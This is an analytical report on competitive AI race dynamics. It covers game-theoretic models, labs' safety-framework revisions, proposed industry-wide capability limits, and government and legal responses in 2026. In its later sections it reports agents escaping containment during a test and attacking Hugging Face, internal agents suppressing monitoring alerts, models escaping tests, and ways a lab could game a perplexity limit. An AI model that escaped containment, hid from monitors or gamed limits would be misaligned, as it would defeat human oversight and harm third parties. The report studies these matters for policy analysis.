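A lab that discovers a danger might slow the race by telling its competitors. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two labs that each have a private way of detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence. A warning can fail because the rival suspects the sender is exaggerating the danger to slow the rival down.

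A calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how much suspicion can weaken a warning. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. It expects its competitor to warn of any real danger, but also to give false warnings in half of the cases where there is none. In 100 such cases, it would expect 20 true warnings and 40 false ones, so a warning raises its estimate only to about 33%. If its managers act only on risks above 50%, they will ignore the warning, even if it is true.

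In the early-warning model, labs also wait for too high a level of risk before they act, because they fear losing their place in the race. The paper calls this a *hysteresis trap*, hysteresis being a system's tendency to stay in its old state after conditions change. Even strong warnings then fail to trigger joint action. A lab that shares only its most alarming evidence can make matters worse by reducing trust in everything it shares. Warnings are most credible when a rival can almost verify the evidence on its own, but such a rival may also be close to building the same dangerous system.

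Ding studies a different problem, in which the rival believes the warning and speeds up because evidence of a dangerous capability also suggests that the other lab has made progress. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found software flaws, restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's Sam Altman later described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing". OpenAI also expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. But the programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

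In Ding's model, the labs that are furthest ahead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they are more likely to keep quiet. Paying labs to report dangers brings out more warnings, but it also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one:

| | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a danger they have found | 18% | 33% |
| Other labs that report a danger they have found | 28% | 50% |
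| Probability that the rival speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |
| Effect of public warnings on accident risk, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the sizes of these effects mean little. More generally, if a lab's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings make accidents less likely, even though they may provoke the rival. The lab would stay silent if warning didn't reduce the overall risk. This is no longer guaranteed if the lab also gains publicity or a subsidy from warning.

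A confidential channel to defenders can help because advanced labs no longer have to choose between alerting a competitor and saying nothing. In the example with the smaller reward, adding the channel cuts from 61% to 8% the probability that a public warning provokes the rival, and warnings then reduce accident risk more than six times as much as they do without it. The channel would not help with a danger that only the competitor could prevent by slowing down.

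### What the race models leave out

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each lab decides only once, so it can't copy a rival's last move, test an agreement for a few months or retaliate when someone breaks it. The models therefore probably leave out ways labs could sustain restraint. They are better suited to a final sprint, in which a lab has no time to respond before someone wins.

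In Gan's model, takeoff unfolds over months, but each lab chooses its pace at the start and can't change it when a rival pulls ahead. Fudenberg and Koh let firms adjust their pace in response to a rival, but the firms can't invest in safety, because safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever they do. Their model also has only two firms, so it can't show whether an agreement would survive the entry of another.

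In both models, the only accident is a catastrophe that ends the competition. Labs never have an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, after which they could add safeguards, lose customers or find their staff too busy to do preventive work. The two-lab simulation later in the report includes such incidents.

The models also differ on whether more danger makes labs more careful. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that slows down reduces the risk of losing its own profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes everything. A firm in that race expects to suffer the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys the technology, so the harm cancels out when the firm compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. More danger then widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy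 a technology that does society more harm than good. Which conclusion applies to a lab depends on whether it believes its own restraint would lower the total risk.

### When customers and courts reward safety

Most of these models leave out customers. Gan's model excludes income from customers, so a safer lab in it can't gain market share. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by contrast, competition for business customers generally raises safety investment.

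Suppose a lab could gain $300 million by skipping some tests and launching a month early. Skipping the tests adds a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the lab $4 billion in damages and lost business. The expected cost is $200 million, so a lab that considers only money skips the tests. If the incident would cost $8 billion, the expected cost is $400 million and the lab runs them.

A large enough penalty for incidents makes a lab more careful, but it does not by itself reverse the rivalry loop, in which one lab's haste pushes another to rush. Suppose a competitor rushes out a model and this makes an early launch worth another $100 million to the lab. The pressure to skip tests still grows. The competitor's haste would make the lab more careful only if it also raised the expected cost of an incident by more than $100 million. If the chance of an incident is 5%, an incident would have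 to become over $2 billion more expensive. That could happen if the competitor's model fails and its customers come to the lab looking for a safer supplier, because an incident would then drive them away again.

If skipping the tests adds only a 0.1% chance of an incident, the cost of the incident would have to rise by more than $100 billion. Markets can therefore reward protection against common failures much more easily than protection against rare disasters. Customers who pay extra for a safer model avoid this problem, because the lab earns the money even if nothing goes wrong. But they can do this only if they can tell which model is safer, and labs publish few figures that would help them. They also have little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

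*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes legal liability, along with sharing the prize, as a way to stop firms from deploying a technology that is too dangerous. Liability can cover harm to outsiders, and a court judgment falls on the firm that caused the harm. This gives the firm a reason to hold back that a catastrophe hurting every firm does not. The paper argues that a smaller disaster would not slow the race on its own, because the winner would still take everything. A disaster that led courts to hold developers liable could have more effect. But a lab cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no court to award them.

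An incident can damage the reputation of one lab or of the whole industry. If customers leave the lab that caused it for a competitor, each lab has a strong reason to be careful. If the incident reduces trust in AI generally, the lab that caused it bears only part of the loss, just as it bears only part of the danger in Gan's model. But a shared reputation also gives labs a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants, partly because another accident at any one of them would have threatened the whole industry.

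Customers may also want a less safe product, as the complaints about GPT-4o's replacement showed. A competitor could have attracted those users with a more flattering chatbot, which would have intensified the race to lower standards.

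## How labs' written safety commitments change under competition

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on the safeguards it requires at each level of AI capability. Labs date each version, so outsiders can see which rules changed, when, and what reason the lab gave. A lab could shorten its tests without changing its framework, but these documents are still the best public record of how competitors affect its standards.

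### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on April 15, 2025, covers the possibility that another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

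The last condition limits how far the clause can lower OpenAI's standards. Suppose three labs have safeguards with strengths of 80, 70 and 40. The first lab could use such a clause to drop to 41, but no further. The clause alone therefore can't produce an endless race to the bottom, but it does let the least careful lab's safeguards determine how low the others may go.

Whether relaxing safeguards adds to the overall risk depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, every poorly protected model adds to the risk. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better reason to relax safeguards against misuse than against loss of control.

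Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported two other changes. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high" risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This was partly a change of wording, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would address that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use.

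Experts disagreed about the update. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause about rivals showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), but was happy overall that it had updated the framework. Others praised the framework's clearer risk categories. A researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, which would be a reason to drop the test even without competitors.

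OpenAI's published policies now cover manipulation again. In 2026 the company released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of the risks named in the EU's code of practice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other labs did.

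The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. Many of them loosened one rule and tightened another. In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. It also allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly, a pattern that resembles the capability trap. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a required sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous capability, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That difficulty is real, but uncertainty about where the dangerous capability begins is also a reason to keep a large buffer.

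In a narrower change on May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who steals a model, from the threats that its third safety level had to withstand. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with biological weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument may be sound, but the change made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level.

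On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The company justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

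The race models give this argument mixed support. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint led its two rivals to slow down too, so the total danger fell. But the model leaves out the lost safety research, and a lab that stops releasing AI models may lose the income that funds that research.

### What replaced the promise

Both of the new policy's commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

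| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
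| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the race models, the pressure to cut safety is greatest in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. Neither of the first two commitments covers that situation. The second commitment also becomes less likely to apply as more labs catch up. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of having strong protections, the chance that they all do is 51% with three competitors and 26% with six. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

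The second and third commitments could make the rivalry loop improve safety. If a competitor strengthens its safeguards, Anthropic has to improve its own, and a competitor with a similar rule would then do the same. This works only if labs can see one another's safeguards well enough to compare them.

Version 3.0 also added requirements. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, both have to approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, but says it will try not to lower them simply because it missed them.

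The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee noted that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the post, a critic replied that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on other companies, and called the change "massive". Both can be right, since readers could know that the commitments might change without expecting them to.

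In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had essentially given up hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic abandon the commitments openly rather than break them silently later or change the policy just before a release.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, setting out capability levels at which models could cause severe harm and the kinds of protection each level might need. In the second version, in February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic gave much the same reason a year later. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind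 did not promise to announce any adjustment publicly or to remain more protective than the rival.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI had stopped testing for persuasion. The two labs faced similar competition and had access to much of the same research, so competition and research can't fully explain why they moved in opposite directions.

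### Testing the revisions for drift

Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether revisions to safety commitments follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to drift. It would also be a sign of drift if provisions for adjusting to competitors became more entrenched.

| Date | Change | What may have prompted it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
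| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic assesses models less often and drops the sixfold buffer | Its experience of hurried evaluations | Ambiguous: a safety reason for looser rules |
| February 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind makes its safeguards partly dependent on other developers | A strong Chinese model two weeks earlier, or a summit deadline six days later | Ambiguous |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust requirements if a rival is careless | Competition, which the clause names; OpenAI launched o3 the next day | Closer to drift |
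| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | A new threat analysis, or the launch of Claude Opus 4 eight days later | Ambiguous |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a level for harmful manipulation | Research on manipulation | Closer to learning |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | What it expected competitors to do | Closer to drift, but disputed |
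| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust request outside reviews of risk reports | No obvious event | Stricter, cause unclear |

By February 2026, all three companies' safety frameworks included provisions that depend on competitors' behaviour, as the drift explanation predicts. But Anthropic's provisions can also require the company to become safer when a competitor does, a difference that a count of such provisions would not show.

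The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because competitors release models so often. If they released 24 important models a year at random times, there would be a 60% chance of at least one in the two weeks before any given day, so a revision two weeks after a competitor's launch could easily be a coincidence. The timing of the February 2025 revision is also ambiguous. DeepSeek had released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download, on January 20, but AI companies had also agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for a Paris summit that began on February 10.

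Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is ambiguous for a different reason. The employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, so no single launch in early 2026 can explain it. Anthropic cited no new evidence that its models were safer than it had thought. It had changed its mind about whether pausing alone would help, and Barkett and colleagues' test has no category for learning about competitors. Readers who accept Anthropic's argument will think the lab corrected a mistaken strategy. Others will think it dropped a demanding promise before it had to keep it.

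Labs' actions outside their frameworks can be easier to classify. Heath reported that OpenAI paused frontier training after the Hugging Face break-in. This was a stricter decision after new safety information, as would be expected if the lab were learning.

### Limits that labs would share

If labs relax their safety commitments because competitors might not keep similar ones, an agreement that binds them all could remove that reason. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs had a shared set of safety standards.

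In November he suggested a way to measure how far each lab had got. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* is its average prediction error:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

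On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* by proposing that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after showing that they had enough safeguards for the next level. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

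An enforced limit would weaken the rivalry loop. The first lab to reach the limit would have to wait, so it would gain less from rushing, and its competitors would have less reason to rush after it. Labs might even compete to show that they could monitor their models, since this would let them proceed. Perplexity is a practical measure here because a lab can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, long before releasing a product. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms can sustain a slower pace only if each quickly notices when the other speeds up.

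### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises these problems.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

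The measure is also easy to game. A lab could change its training so that the model predicts text less well without becoming less capable. For example, it might keep the kind of text used to calculate the score out of pretraining, then teach the model the same material later. Competitors would see that the score had stopped improving but could not tell whether the lab was holding back or cheating. Each lab would have a reason to suspect the others, and the rivalry loop would continue.

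Labs could comply with a limit on pretraining but put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has models practise on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would produce policy resistance if labs shifted their race to a stage of training where accidents are more likely.

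Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also applied to the leading labs, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The actual slowdown might be smaller, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more researchers and computing power into other methods.

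Another, simpler obstacle to a common number is that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Labs could solve this by testing all their models on the same text and measuring the error per character. They would have to keep the text secret, because a lab that had seen it could train its model to do badly on it.

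Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A lab would find it harder to stay under every limit while racing. But some of these can be measured only later in development, and labs would have to agree on what counts as evading a monitor. The choice of measures also affects which lab has to slow down first, so each lab has a reason to prefer limits that its competitors would reach first.

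### Waiting before the next model

Kaplan's measures could support a plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law and described what Anthropic was already doing. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

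A fixed wait slows the reinforcing loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and it has a larger effect as the loop gets faster. Suppose each model takes 90 days to build and work on the next can't start until the wait is over. A lab could build about four models a year with no wait, 3.5 with a 14-day wait and 2.4 with a 60-day wait. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, the lab could build about 36 models a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and 5 with a 60-day wait. In practice, the wait would slow the lab less than this because people and older models could keep working during it.

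The wait may be easier to check than perplexity, because an inspector with access to a lab's records could see when the lab finished a model and when it first used it for research. But a lab could declare a model unfinished, or use several slightly older models instead. Anthropic would also have to decide whether to keep its own 14-day wait if a competitor without one began to pull ahead.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not appear to regard a six-week delay as a serious loss. They might react differently to a 90-day wait that only Anthropic observed.

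In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for one, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. An outside body that set the limits and checked that labs followed them would answer part of his objection. It would also give a lab more reason to believe that its competitors were slowing down too.

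## How the public and governments respond

An outside body would usually need authority from a government to hold labs to common limits, and governments tend to act after something has gone wrong. In the outside-pressure loop, an incident reaches the news, people become concerned, politicians act, and new rules or lawsuits make labs more careful. Each step takes time and can weaken the incident's effect on labs.

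| Step | How the signal weakens | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to news coverage | The lab doesn't notice the incident or doesn't disclose it | Investigating, and deciding what to publish |
| Coverage to public concern | Other news displaces it, or readers think it doesn't affect them | Concern may build up only over several incidents |
| Concern to political action | Voters care more about other issues, or opponents block a bill | Elections and legislative calendars |
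| Political action to rules or liability | Negotiators weaken the bill, or a court rejects the claim | Drafting, phase-in periods and appeals |
| Rules or liability to changed behaviour | Labs comply on paper, or nobody checks | Hiring staff and building safeguards |

If each of the five steps passed on 70% of the pressure it received, labs would feel only 17% of the original pressure. A step can also amplify pressure. If the public reacted one and a half times as strongly as the coverage warranted and the other four steps still passed on 70%, labs would feel 36%.

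Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, journalists relying on OpenAI's disclosures could have covered at most about a third of the incidents.

### The AI Safety Camp model

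In June 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for small-group AI safety projects, published a system dynamics model of this loop. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, divides the loop into three layers. The bottom layer, reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. The middle layer, perception, contains the harms people see now and those they expect. In the response layer at the top, industry influence, activism and public concern shape domestic and international regulation, which restrains development in the bottom layer.

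Four loops do most of the work:

- *Capability* is reinforcing: better AI attracts investment and provides better tools for building the next system.
- *Safety research* is balancing: researchers use better AI to improve control over it, but they compete with capability research for resources.
- *Grievance and regulation* is balancing: present harms and the fear of losing control add to public grievance, which leads to rules that limit capability. Activists speed this up.
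- *Lobbying* is reinforcing: as the economy comes to depend on AI, companies have more money to spend on resisting restrictions, so AI grows further.

WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that anything that removes a step or shortens a delay is valuable. A transparency law that looks weak could therefore matter if it helped a government respond sooner to the next incident. They think amplifying the response matters even more. For example, people might react to what an incident implies about the future as well as to the damage it did, or politicians might go further than voters demand.

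### When limits catch up with growth

The team also built a much smaller model, in which a quantity feeds its own growth while a limit tries to catch up. Growth levels off only if the gap between the two turns into new limits faster than capability accelerates. These equations behave in that way:

gap = capability − limits

growth in capability per year = a × gap

growth in limits per year = k × gap

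The gap shrinks only if k is larger than a. Suppose that capability starts at 100, limits start at 0 and a is 0.5.

| Ratio k ÷ a | Capability after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 510 | 1,763 | Grows exponentially |
| 1 | 150 | 350 | 600 | Grows by 50 a year |
| 1.5 | 150 | 253 | 289 | Levels off at 300 |

The three cases look the same after one year, so early data on capability alone would not show which one a society was in.

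Meeting the condition does not guarantee safety. With these starting values, capability levels off at 100 + 100 ÷ (ratio − 1), which is 1,100 for a ratio of 1.1. If AI became uncontrollable at 400, a government that achieved that ratio would still not stop capability from passing that point.

The equations also assume that governments respond immediately. If new limits instead depend on the gap two years earlier, and the ratio is 1.5, capability reaches about 859 before the limits overtake it, almost three times the level it reaches without the delay.

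WillPetillo and colleagues say they lacked the time and tools for a sensitivity analysis, which would test whether the full model's results hold up when its numbers change. They also revised the logic whenever it produced an outcome they found implausible, so plausible output is not evidence that the model is right. The model represents headline incidents as a smooth average rate, although politicians often respond to a single shocking event. The team regards the simulation mainly as a consistency check and considers the diagram of causes more useful.

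### From the break-in to a lawsuit

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, shows that politicians can propose measures quickly but take much longer to impose them.

| Days after disclosure | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 | House members unveil a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models |
| 28 | OpenAI announces new safeguards |
| 34 | A congressman seeks to add rules on containing models to another bill |
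| 69 | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 70 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 71 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 118 | California sues OpenAI |

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the first bill, which explicitly responded to the break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) covers a proposal by Representative Suhas Subramanyam that also explicitly responded to it. Subramanyam's containment proposal suits the incident better than a rule about releases would, because the agents escaped during a test. A law that required more tests of dangerous capabilities without requiring better containment could create more opportunities for escape.

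Details like this don't always reach politicians. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states seeking answers from OpenAI, according to City & State PA (2026). The state Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, which would suggest a different remedy.

California went furthest by suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He is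 claiming that deployment pressure reduced OpenAI's safety margin, and a court may now examine evidence for this claim that outsiders have never seen.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. The company also listed steps it has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

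Most of those changes came before the suit, so the suit can't have caused them. Fear of legal action may have contributed, since Bonta announced an investigation in September. Public concern may also have influenced OpenAI directly, without government action. The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Sam Altman told CNBC that the company needed to make confident safety cases "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". Still, OpenAI responded faster than the state did.

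### What liability could change

California Attorney General Rob Bonta is using existing state law rather than waiting for a new AI law. He is relying on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance rules, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. This approach bypasses the legislature, where much of the delay occurs in the AI Safety Camp model.

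The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation, 400,000 customers would bring the total to $1 billion, even with one defendant. The state's other demands could cost more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking court orders that would change how the company works.

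The suit could lead labs to disclose more or less. Boone reports that Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its admission in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other labs may therefore decide to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so publishing less would carry a legal risk too.

At least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users before Florida did on June 1, but the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes Florida's suit as the first by a state. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the suit's legal grounds. A state has to show that a company was careless to prove negligence, but not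 to establish *strict liability*, so a lab could have to pay even if it had followed the best practices available.

This difference matters for AI agents because a lab may lose control of one despite taking reasonable care. Strict liability would give the lab a reason to find better precautions than its competitors use, or to hold back an experiment that nobody knows how to contain. It would also punish labs for accidents they couldn't have prevented.

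At a Senate hearing on September 30, Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### The federal government in autumn 2026

Federal politicians reacted to people's warnings as well as to incidents. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was the main motive for a bipartisan bill that senators were negotiating in September. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the two parties had not agreed on a text and that the committee could not consider one until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

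On September 29, Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

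*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review both. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later.

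The administration then moved both toward and away from oversight. Reuters reported in early November that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Meanwhile, a White House task force set deadlines for the accord's promises. Labs must hire their auditors by December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

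Oversight has therefore grown even as the president has rejected regulation. But a lab that hires its own auditor can also replace it. To avoid this, Barkett and colleagues wanted evaluators that labs don't fund and can't shut out.

Congress has become more active since the election. On November 19, 26 House members founded a caucus on AI safety, citing the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's later disclosure that its own models had escaped from tests. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) describes the seven Republicans among them as a notable number given the White House's position.

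By early December, Congress had three serious bills on the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the administration already does. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

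The SAFE AI Act is the strictest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as the agents did against Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow, which would directly raise the limits in the small growth model. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would start after 18 months.

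### A law that followed an incident

The break-in has not yet led to a federal law, but California passed a state law after a different kind of harm. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that October and later supported SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, 22 months after Setzer's death. Operators must now have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide, and must regularly remind users they know are children to take breaks.

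Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, before the law took effect. The company also faced lawsuits and press attention, so the law was probably only one of its reasons.

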